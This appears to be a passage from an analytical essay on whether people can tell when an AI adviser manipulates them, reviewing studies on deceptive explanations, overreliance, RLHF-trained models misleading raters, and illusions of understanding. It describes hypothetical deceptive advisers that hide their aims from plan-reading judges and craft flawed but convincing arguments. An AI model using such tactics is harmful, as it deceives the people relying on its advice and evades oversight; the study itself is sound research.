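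Comparing manipulative replies with neutral ones does not help either. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), an experiment with 120 people, compared replies that used tactics such as authority framing and emotional urgency with neutral replies that had comparable content. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of framing, but a flaw in the content would appear in both sets of replies, and the adviser's argument would count as neutral.

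Measuring belief change doesn't distinguish the versions either, because the councillor ends up equally convinced in all four. An honest engineer who explained a safe design well would score as high as a deceiver. Google DeepMind (2025) nevertheless describes its warning level for harmful manipulation in terms of how far a model could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour. That is a reasonable measure of a model's potential for misuse, but it doesn't show whether a particular conversation was manipulative.

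King (2026), summarizing the DeepMind work in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, contrasts a model that gives you facts and improves your health with one that uses fear and damages it. Version B fits neither case because it has the calm method of the first and the bad result of the second.

Two further kinds of information could expose version B. The first is the adviser's own reasoning. A judge like the one in CogManip, which reads a model's private strategy, could see that the adviser calculated that the barrier would fail but replied that it was safe. This would work even on an obfuscated argument, because the judge would not have to find the flawed step.

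Reading a model's reasoning works only if the reasoning is available and complete. Yue et al. and Smith et al. both told their models to write down their plans, and an adviser that left its aim out of its notes would pass this check. Reading the notes would probably not expose version C, where an adviser trained to please may have no plan to record, and there is no deception to find in version D.

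The second kind of information is the truth about the barrier. An evaluator who knows that the design is unsafe can see that the adviser argued for something false. This is true of version B, but the evaluator cannot tell it from version D if the honest mistake also led to a false conclusion. In version C, the adviser may happen to be right, and one conversation cannot show that it would have argued just as well for the opposite. But many conversations on questions with known answers could show how much more often it succeeds when it argues for the truth.

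### Why count cues anyway

Counting cues still makes sense if most of the manipulation that AI systems now attempt is crude. Even when Akbulut and colleagues told their model not to deceive anyone, about one in eleven of its policy replies contained a cue, most often an appeal to fear, an appeal to guilt or an attack on some group. People can object to these without an expert's help. But there is little evidence that crude tactics are the most common, because evaluators mostly find what is on their lists. Evidence about how well manipulative AI content works in the real world is also limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In CogManip, the bluntest strategies on the list, flatly denying facts and refusing to admit an error, never appeared in 13,000 conversations, while concealment was common. That comparison is uncertain, since the models had hidden objectives and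 the judge could read their plans.

Developers can also measure cues before a model reaches the public and has a chance to harm anyone. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities, including harmful manipulation, before the first external release of a new frontier model. Akbulut and colleagues hoped cue counts might also predict a model's effect on people, which would have reduced the need for large experiments. Their results give little support to that hope, so a low count before release is weak evidence that a model will not mislead people.

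The best reason for counting cues is that process matters even when the outcome is good. Suppose the cheaper barrier is safe, as in version A, but the adviser falsely tells the councillor that the offer expires at midnight and adds that her neighbours will blame her if she hesitates. She votes for the right design. Checking the conclusion would reveal nothing wrong, and measuring belief change would show only that she was convinced. Counting cues would catch the false deadline and the pressure, both of which she would have good reason to resent.

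## How AI explanations affect people who cannot check them

The councillor's adviser convinced her with an explanation, without pressure or flattery. To test the effect of explanations, researchers have given people a question and an AI's answer, sometimes with the AI's reasons, and counted how often they accept the answer. Researchers call it overreliance when people follow an AI's advice even though it is wrong. Many designers hoped that explanations would reduce overreliance, because people who can see the reasons should notice when they are bad. Like the bypassing test, that hope depends on the assumption that people who engage with an argument can tell how good it is.

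### Reasons for right answers and wrong ones

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The researchers used only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Participants had help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose answers were right half the time and came with or without an explanation and with or without three links to sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of correctness, explanation and sources. The explanations came from ChatGPT, which the researchers had asked to justify both the right answer and the wrong one.

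The table gives the share of people who ended up with the same answer as Theta.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Even when people saw only Theta's answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. The useful comparison is therefore along each row. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

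Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong and offered links, people who clicked got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. Some of that gap may be because careful people click more. The links were also real and relevant, which is not always true of the sources AI systems cite.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, which would make Brazil's share about half. People still agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it did not. The contradictions seem to have made a difference, but Kim and colleagues had not planned them, and the three questions may have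 differed from the rest in other ways.

None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so a contradiction was a sure sign of error. The lack of one was much weaker evidence that the answer was right. Suppose a reader knew that Theta was right half the time and caught every contradiction. She would be left with 12 explanations for right answers and nine for wrong ones, so she should be about 57% confident in an answer whose explanation doesn't contradict itself. If she knows nothing else, she might as well accept the answer, but she has little reason to feel sure. In the experiment, explanations made people more confident in both right and wrong answers.

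### Explanations written to deceive

Theta's wrong answers were ordinary mistakes from the participants' point of view. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested an AI that tried to justify falsehoods. The 589 participants gave 11,780 ratings of news headlines, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its own verdict, and the participant could revise the rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only the verdicts, while others also saw a reason for each one, written by the language model GPT-3. For example, the AI called a false headline about a Planned Parenthood announcement true, on the grounds that the organisation had announced a bus tour.

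A wrong AI verdict with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by about 1.7. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points, respectively. As in Kim's experiment, the AI's verdict accounted for most of the effect, and the explanation added to it.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.4 points on true headlines and 0.3 on false ones. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and they suggest that the deceptive explanations were more novel or more emotional. Another possible reason is that people's first guesses were often right. If someone already believes a true headline, an honest explanation can raise their rating only a little, but a deceptive one can lower it a lot.

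Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if the verdict has to be true whenever the explanation is. People's belief in a false headline was about 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation supporting it was invalid than when it was valid. Validity made no significant difference when the explanation attacked a true headline. A reader who knows nothing about a subject can sometimes see that a reason does not support its conclusion, but she has no such clue when a valid argument starts from a false premise.

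People who did well on a test of whether they question their first answer were no better at resisting the deceptive verdicts. People who said they knew a lot about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation, though they may have overrated their knowledge.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also covers trivia questions, and the researchers seem to have made at least one factual mistake themselves. One example treats the statement that a plane's black box is black as true and the explanation that the box is painted bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This does not affect the results for headlines.

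### Moles, rashes and medical training

Both experiments tested members of the public. The best comparison between laypeople and experts comes from a dermatology study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. The figures here are from its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

In the part for laypeople, 623 participants without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and judged whether a mark was melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI model also gave an answer, which was right for ten photographs and wrong for two. Participants saw the answer in one of four forms. The changes below are percentage-point differences from the same people's accuracy without the AI.

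| What came with the AI's answer | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Its confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| A heat map of the image | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| A written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each form that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. One would expect this if the extra material made people follow the AI more often without helping them judge it. Most of the effect again came from the answer itself. Compared with the AI's confidence alone, a written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong.

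Even so, if those two effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, a written explanation would improve people's decisions on average whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. In the experiment it was right 83% of the time, and the written explanations raised overall accuracy by 7.7 points, against 4.8 for the confidence score. A designer who cares about average results therefore has a reason to include them. But laypeople gained because the AI was usually right and they deferred to it more, so simply telling them to trust the AI might have worked as well. An average gain also does little to protect the councillor if her adviser chooses when to mislead her, as in version B.

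Most of the misleading explanations applied real medical criteria loosely to ambiguous features, and few described signs that weren't there. For example, when the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, it pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and a layperson could see some in the photograph.

The expert part of the study asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin conditions in their own words. Their accuracy hardly changed when the AI was wrong, whatever came with its answer. Xu and colleagues interpret this as resilience, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. Without the AI, the physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. If a physician was wrong alone and then adopted the AI's wrong answer, measured accuracy would not change.

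To compare people on the same task, the researchers also recruited 320 medical students. They classed people as deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI was right, and found a higher proportion of deferential people among students than among physicians. This measure does not distinguish deference from a lack of skill on the cases the AI got wrong. Even so, the difference is in the same direction as in the comparison with the public.

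Physicians were less resilient when they saw the AI's answer before forming a view. When the AI gave a written explanation, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher if they saw its answer first.

### What an explanation is for

Xuhai Xu, who led the research, said in a Columbia DBMI news article, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, but for people with less experience, the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

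This also explains the effect of the order. A physician who has already made a diagnosis can compare it with the AI's reasons. One who reads the reasons first may interpret the rash in light of them, using their knowledge to fill out the explanation instead of testing it. Similarly, a layperson told to notice a mole's irregular border may look for one, find it, and feel that they have checked the explanation.

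An explanation is evidence for an answer only if it would probably have looked worse had the answer been wrong. A dermatologist has seen thousands of moles and knows how many harmless ones are lopsided, so she can recognize a poor explanation. A layperson who finds explanations for right and wrong answers equally convincing can't use them to tell whether an answer is right. The AI's answer may deserve some trust because the AI is usually right, but the explanation should not change how much the layperson trusts it, and in the experiments explanations increased people's trust.

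The mistake is understandable. Fluent, detailed reasons are a fair sign that a person knows a subject, because most people who don't know a subject cannot talk about it coherently for long. They are a much poorer sign when one system can write good reasons for either answer, as ChatGPT did for Kim's experiment.

Laypeople who never got a case right when the AI was wrong had started with a lower accuracy (65.8%) than the others (72.5%). In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the most likely to be misled by it.

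*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes a large experiment that varied how persuasive the AI's explanations were. Neither the more nor the less persuasive explanations made people meaningfully more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made it harder for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

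### Experts with nothing to test against

If experts do better because they can test an explanation, their advantage should shrink on questions their knowledge does not settle, and two experiments suggest that it does.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 real entries to a health equity competition run by MIT Solve. "Expert" was loosely defined as someone with a connection to MIT Solve, such as an employee, sponsor or reviewer. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some also saw its reasons. On factual criteria, the reasons made no difference to how often screeners followed the recommendation. On criteria that called for personal judgement, screeners followed it 12 percentage points more often when it came with reasons. Experts and volunteers behaved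 alike.

Screeners who saw the AI's reasons followed it more, but their decisions were no better than those of colleagues who saw only its recommendation. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), a later account of the same experiment, reports this result from 3,002 decisions. It also reports that both groups with AI help did better than screeners working alone. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a further version, in which only the bare recommendations improved on unaided screening and the reasons led screeners to reject more entries that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The versions differ on whether recommendations with reasons beat having no AI, but in each the reasons made screeners follow the AI more without improving their decisions.

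The second experiment used participants with a clearer claim to expertise. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what caused what. Each analysed a dataset with an AI agent and recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy. At four points in the analysis, they chose between two defensible options. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

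The specialists were not overrelying on the AI in the usual sense, since neither option was wrong. But the agent resembles the adviser in version C of the councillor's case, which would have argued just as well for the opposite conclusion. Its arguments were sound enough for specialists to accept, but those who did were, in most cases, accepting the result of a coin flip. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made.

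### A format that may help radiologists

A trial with radiologists seems at first to show the opposite, that detailed reasoning helps experts catch an AI's mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short description. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

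Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors.

Their other figures only partly support that conclusion. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and on 15 when it gave a plain diagnosis, so some of the radiologists' advantage came from better advice. When the researchers kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect, though they point out that this also removes cases where the AI's help mattered most. The step-by-step group still did better in a different analysis that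 adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct.

When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time after step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% after a plain answer, so the reasoning did not help them reject bad advice. With the list, they adopted the wrong diagnosis at the top 80% of the time. The step-by-step format may still have made them readier to accept correct diagnoses, which would be useful. Radiologists in that group also rejected about seven in ten wrong diagnoses, which fits the idea that experts test advice against their own knowledge.

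### When checking is worth the effort

Many people who could check an explanation don't bother. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues argued that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes how this would explain the disappointing results of earlier experiments. Some used tasks so easy that people could do them without the explanation, while others used hard tasks with explanations that were just as hard to follow.

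The researchers tested the idea with mazes of three levels of difficulty. An AI indicated which exit was correct, and some people also got an explanation, either as turn-by-turn directions or as a picture with the route drawn in red. In two other versions, the route either stopped where it hit a wall or changed from red to blue there. The directions did not reduce overreliance at any level, because following them took as much work as solving the maze. Pictures that showed the route running into a wall reduced it, most of all in the hardest mazes. Overreliance also fell when the researchers offered a bonus for correct answers.

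A 200-step engineering argument is more like the turn-by-turn directions than the coloured route. The councillor already has enough motivation to check it, since people's houses are at stake, and she gives up a weekend to try. Higher stakes might make her give up another. Anyone who puts in the effort will find the wall in a maze, but effort alone will not show her that a formula does not apply to the soil. The account therefore explains overreliance in people who could check and choose not to, but explains less about people who can't.

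An AI's answer makes people who cannot check it less willing to withhold judgment. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer hard questions or decline. The AI's advice was wrong by design. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in these experiments the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 44% without the AI to 3% with it, and the share of correct answers fell from 27% to 9%. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes made people decline more often, but still much less than without the AI. Because the advice was always wrong, the experiments do not show whether people would be worse off with an AI that is usually right.

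An AI could also give people less to be persuaded by, replacing its explanation with an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and two colleagues compared the two approaches. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports that people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained itself and 37.5% when it gave the estimate. The first version of the paper presented this result as a paradox of persuasion. In August 2026 the researchers published a revision, in which the differences between the four kinds of help they tested narrowly missed statistical significance, and concluded that no single kind works best everywhere.

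### Training on approval

In most of these experiments, the researchers decided when the AI would be wrong, but ordinary training can also affect how convincing wrong answers are. Developers often train models on human ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters cannot tell whether an answer is right, the training rewards answers that seem right. Kim and colleagues note that people tend to favour longer, more detailed explanations, and that training on their preferences would push models to produce them.

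In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models using human feedback, then gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a text and 18 on programming problems. In 2025, other researchers examined the code and attributed much of this increase to bugs that made the training unrealistic. They fixed the bugs, repeated one of the experiments and did not find the effect. Training on human feedback does create an incentive to produce convincing answers, since raters can reward only what they perceive, but the 2024 experiments are poor evidence of how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

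### Wrong answers that somebody could refute

An informed person could have refuted nearly all the wrong answers in these experiments. Anyone can look up Brazil's population, journalists had already checked headlines like those Danry's team used, and a dermatologist can often tell a mole from a melanoma. The participants could not check the explanations in the minute or so they spent on each, but the researchers knew which answers were wrong because someone else could check them. No participant faced an obfuscated argument, which has a flaw that even an able opponent cannot find.

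The things that helped people in these studies may not help against an obfuscated argument. Kim's participants did better when they could follow a link to the correct fact or when an explanation contradicted itself, and Danry's did better when the reason did not support the conclusion. But an obfuscated argument can be consistent, and each of its steps can look as good as the steps of a sound one. Experience helps a dermatologist because she has seen how earlier diagnoses turned out, but an engineer may never have seen an argument like the councillor's.

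The tendency to follow wrong advice more readily when it comes with reasons is more likely to carry over, since laypeople showed it even when the errors were much easier to find. It might not, though, because Theta's explanations were single paragraphs. Someone who accepts a paragraph about the population of Brazil might be warier of a 200-step argument about a flood barrier, or might ask for a second opinion before voting.

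The explanations in these experiments also came from older models: GPT-3 in Danry's, and versions of GPT-4 in the skin, screening and radiology experiments. Current models make fewer of the mistakes that these experiments relied on, such as giving a population figure that contradicts the answer it is meant to support. People will therefore see fewer wrong answers, but the flaws in those that remain may be harder to spot. People who use the same system for months can also learn from how its advice turns out, which nobody could do in a 15-minute experiment.

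## The feeling of having understood an argument

If someone asked the councillor whether she had evaluated the engineering argument, she would probably say that she had followed it and that it had convinced her. Her answer would not show whether the adviser persuaded her through her reasoning, because she would be reporting felt understanding, the sense of having grasped an argument, which a person can have without having grasped it. She would give the same honest answer in all four versions of the case.

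### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested how well people judge their own understanding of things like zippers and can openers. Gaviria and Corredor describe the procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024). Participants learned to use a seven-point scale through examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

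In studies where people rated how well they understood devices such as zippers and then tried to explain them, their ratings fell. People believe they can explain how something works in more detail than they can, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers estimated from two of the studies that the fall was about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. People overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of national capitals, film plots or how to cook pasta. One likely reason is that most people have tried to name a capital or cook pasta and have seen the result, while few have tried to explain a zipper.

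The illusion also affects policy questions like the councillor's. Fernbach et al. (2013) found that after people tried to explain in detail how a public policy would work, they rated their understanding lower and held more moderate views. Listing their reasons for supporting the policy had neither effect. So if a colleague asks the councillor why she prefers the cheaper barrier, she can recite the adviser's reasons and feel no less sure. Most of the causal inference specialists did much the same when they defended their choices with the AI agent's points.

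An elected official may also feel that she ought to understand flood defences. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found that people overestimate their understanding more on topics they think they should know about, but their 2024 experiment with 255 students did not replicate this effect.

Part of the illusion may come from how people interpret the question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people who say they understand how a device works may be answering an easier question, whether they know how to use it. Similarly, when the councillor says "I followed it", she could mean that every sentence made sense, or that she could have told a sound step from an unsound one. She can truthfully report the first, but the bypassing test requires the second.

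Having her explain the argument back and then rate her understanding again would not find the gaps either. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues showed in *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (2022) that explaining one thing, such as a zipper, also lowers people's rating of how well they understand something unrelated, such as how snow forms. Explaining seems to make people humbler in general, so a lower rating afterwards does not mean that she has noticed a specific gap.

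### When an argument is easy to read

Psychologists use the word fluency for how easy it feels to take something in. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *The seductions of clarity*, reviews research showing that people more readily accept an idea if it is easy to grasp, familiar, or even just printed in a more legible font. This habit can be reasonable, because ease often comes from experience. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach concluded from a Bayesian analysis that fluency is a good guide to truth when a person meets more true statements than false ones, and that it becomes a better guide as the proportion of true statements rises.

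Someone whose AI system is nearly always right will do well most of the time by trusting arguments that read easily. But this helps her spot the exceptions only if unsound arguments read clearly less often than sound ones. Suppose sound arguments read clearly 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. A reader who starts undecided and finds an argument clear should be 75% confident that it is sound (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3)). If a skilled writer can make unsound arguments read clearly 90% of the time too, the reader should stay at 50%, even though the argument feels just as clear.

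### A feeling that ends inquiry

In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argued that both scientists and laypeople treat the feeling of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct, and that the history of science gives them little reason to. Alchemists surely had the feeling. Ptolemy had it too, and saw no point in looking for other causes of falling objects once he was satisfied that the earth sat at the centre of the universe. The feeling has also accompanied true theories. Copernicus wrote that the mind shudders at two alternatives to his sun-centred system, but that reaction was not evidence that his system was correct.

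Trout, a philosopher of science, traces the feeling of understanding partly to two biases, one of which is overconfidence. In a 1977 experiment, when people put the odds that they were right at 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time. At odds between 10,000 to 1 and a million to 1, they were right only 85% to 90% of the time.

The other is hindsight. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, people estimated how likely various outcomes were. When asked to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% remembered them as more accurate than they had been. Similarly, once the councillor knows that the argument concludes that the barrier is safe, each step may look like the one she would have expected.

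Trout suggests that the feeling of having understood may prompt people to stop considering other explanations, and Nguyen builds a theory of manipulation around a similar idea. Because nobody has time to investigate every practical question fully, people take confusion as a signal to keep investigating and clarity as a signal that they have thought enough. Nguyen regards this as a reasonable way to ration attention, and does not blame its failures on laziness or gullibility. But anyone who can produce the feeling of clarity can get people to stop investigating before they find the flaw in an argument.

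Nguyen thinks a manipulator would do this by imitating the experiences that come with real understanding. Scattered facts suddenly fit together, and the person can then easily sort new cases, explain them and pass the explanation on. The imitation only has to last until the target stops investigating. The manipulator can also choose whatever is clearest, since he does not have to get the facts right. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories and numerical scores, such as the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in one number. A manipulator can also make the alternative confusing, so that people spend their attention on it. An adviser who wanted the town to choose the cheaper barrier could describe the expensive one with many confusing qualifications.

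Nguyen calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. If it is right, it offers a defence of the bypassing test. The councillor reasons properly until she stops, but in version B the adviser controls the moment on Sunday evening when she decides that she has done enough. This would bypass her reason while looking like careful thought.

I don't think the defence succeeds. A clear and honest engineer in version A produces the same feeling and the same decision to stop. Clarity is objectionable only when it is more than the argument deserves, and nobody can tell that without knowing how good the argument is. Nguyen's account works better for version C. He points out that conditions can become hostile to inquiry without anyone intending it, and a system trained on people's approval could learn to write answers that feel finished even though nobody designed it to deceive.

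### Where the feeling can be trusted

People could hardly reason if the sense that a conclusion follows were worthless. The philosopher Nicholas Shea thinks it plausible that steps of inference come with feelings that roughly track how reliable that kind of step is. On this view, the feelings help people keep the patterns of reasoning that serve them well and drop the others. Two papers by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues, both listed in Gwern's *‘illusion-of-depth bias’ directory*, report that "aha" experiences predict correct solutions and that artificially induced ones make facts feel true.

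Feedback seems to make the difference. Trout concedes in a footnote that a rigorous schedule of feedback can cure overconfidence, but adds that scientists rarely get anything like it. Nguyen distinguishes subjects with obvious tests of success from subjects without them. People can tell that a theory of bridge-building is wrong when the bridges keep falling down. Moral theories have no such test, and a layperson has no easy way to check climate science.

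A flood barrier isn't tested until the next great flood, and the councillor will probably vote on only one barrier in her life. She could reasonably trust her feeling that something is wrong with the town's annual budget, because she has seen many budgets and how they turned out. Study without such feedback may not be enough to make these feelings reliable. Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overestimate their ability to explain topics from their own field of training, though not everyday topics.

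### Longer answers and surer readers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a language model's answers from its explanations alone. They showed 301 people living in the US 40 questions each, with the model's answers, and had them estimate the probability that each answer was correct. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The participants' estimates gave 59% to 60%, while the models' own internal probabilities, which the participants could not see, gave about 75% to 78%.

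In a second experiment the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version had no explanation, only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People were more confident in the answers after long explanations than after short ones, and more confident after short ones than after none. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the statistical evidence favoured no real difference.

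How confident the model sounded mattered more. When it said "I am not sure", people lowered their estimates of how likely its answer was to be right, as they should. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the default explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, presumably because knowing that an answer is doubtful does not help people find a better one.

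The study used old models, and the researchers had picked questions that the models answered correctly only 50% to 63% of the time. A confident reader of a current model will be right more often, but she may still be unable to tell which answers are wrong. The study also measured confidence in answers, which is close to felt understanding, but a reader can trust an answer without thinking she has grasped the reasons for it.

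In the more recent experiments where AI advice was always wrong, people became more confident as they became less accurate, which supports the same conclusion.

Specialists may have the same problem with their own tools. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI can exploit scientists' cognitive limits, so that they believe they understand more about the world than they do. According to the summary in Huxley's *AI traps and illusions*, one such illusion is that people who rely on an algorithm come to see its knowledge as their own. Messeri and Crockett fear a phase of science "in which we produce more but understand less". *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, a later essay, predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes information easier to get. Both this essay and Messeri and Crockett's paper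 argue about what is likely to happen, but neither measures it.

### What the councillor can do with the argument

Trout and Henk de Regt disagree about whether understanding is objective. De Regt defended a more pragmatic view in his reply to Trout, *Making sense of understanding* (2004). Yet *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* notes that both identify understanding by what people can do, such as answering questions and making predictions. That suggests giving the councillor a task that uses the argument instead of asking how she feels about it.

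An engineer could give her a copy of the argument with some steps changed and ask her to mark anything that looks wrong. This is the comparison that reason-responsiveness calls for. Suppose he plants ten arithmetic errors and ten wrong choices of formula, and she finds nine of the arithmetic errors but only one of the wrong formulas. She then reads the original argument and finds no fault in it. Suppose also that she started out 50% confident in the argument and never faults a good step. If any flaw would be in the arithmetic, she can now be about 91% confident that the argument is sound. If it would be in the choice of formula, where an adviser trying to deceive her would put it, she can be only about 53% confident.

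The engineer would also have to mix in unaltered copies, because a reader who marks every step as wrong will catch every error. And a reader who knows that errors may have been planted probably looks harder than one who has asked for advice.

Evaluators could learn more about an AI system from planted errors than the councillor learns about her barrier. They could give many people arguments with planted errors, half in the system's usual style and half in plain prose with the same content. If readers caught fewer errors in the arguments written in the system's style, the style would be weakening their scrutiny, whether or not the conclusions were true. This test would detect the false clarity that Nguyen describes, and the evaluators would need to know only which steps they had changed.

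Another test is to ask people which premise, if false, would overturn the conclusion. A councillor who answers that the barrier would fail if the river rose a metre above its record level understands part of what the argument depends on, while one who answers "if the calculations were wrong" may only have followed the sentences. But the adviser may have told a councillor which premise matters most, so it is better to ask about something it never discussed. The engineer might ask what would happen if the soil drained at a tenth of the assumed speed.

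*Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends that scientists preregister their studies by writing down their predictions and methods before seeing the results. Before reading the argument, the councillor could similarly write down what would make her vote no. That would protect her against hindsight, but it would not tell her whether any premise is true.

She could also try the argument on a new case, such as a town downstream that stands on clay. If one of the formulas holds only for sandy soil and she says the same barrier would work in that town, she has learned the conclusion without its conditions. The conspiracy theories Nguyen describes are extremely easy to apply to new cases, which is part of their attraction. The test therefore has to include cases where the argument does not apply, and someone who knows the right answers has to mark it.

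If she failed any of these tasks, that would show that "I followed it" meant less than it seemed to. If she did well, that would show that she had evaluated the parts of the argument the tasks covered. But the tasks test her, and the four versions of the case differ in the adviser and the argument, so she would do equally well in all four if the flaw lay outside those parts.

A good score on the sampled steps would also be weak evidence that she can assess the whole argument, and a deceptive adviser needs only one step she cannot assess to mislead her. Suppose she cannot assess 20 of the 200 steps, and the engineer questions her on ten chosen at random. She has about a one in three chance of being asked about none of the 20 and getting a perfect score. Even if she could not assess 50 steps, she would get a perfect score about one time in 20.

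An argument can also fail even when every step is acceptable by itself. A word may change meaning between step 30 and step 140, as "the iceberg" did in the physics debates, or two approximations may each be harmless but too rough when combined. To find such a fault, she would have to compare steps with one another, and 200 steps make 19,900 pairs.

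## Whether AI persuades better toward true answers than toward false ones

An engineer who quizzes the councillor learns only whether she understands the steps he asks about. Evaluators can instead have an AI system argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, in front of many people, and record how often people end up agreeing with it. The truth advantage is the system's success rate when it argues for the right answer minus its success rate when it argues for the wrong one. Evaluators can measure this without knowing how any listener reasoned or finding the flaw in any argument.

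Researchers can study many conversations to measure how often people in a person's position are convinced of false claims, even though a single conversation cannot show whether her own belief responds to reasons.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before anyone argues for it, and a persuader convinces people 60% of the time when the claim is true and 55% when it is false. A listener who hears 100 true claims and 100 false ones will accept 60 true and 55 false, so she should be only about 52% confident (60/115) in a claim that convinces her. If the rates were 80% and 20%, she should be 80% confident.

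| Success when arguing for the truth | Success when arguing for a falsehood | Truth advantage | Chance that the claim is true, if she is convinced | Chance that it is true, if she is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | 5 points | 52% | 47% |
| 80% | 20% | 60 points | 80% | 20% |
| 95% | 75% | 20 points | 56% | 17% |
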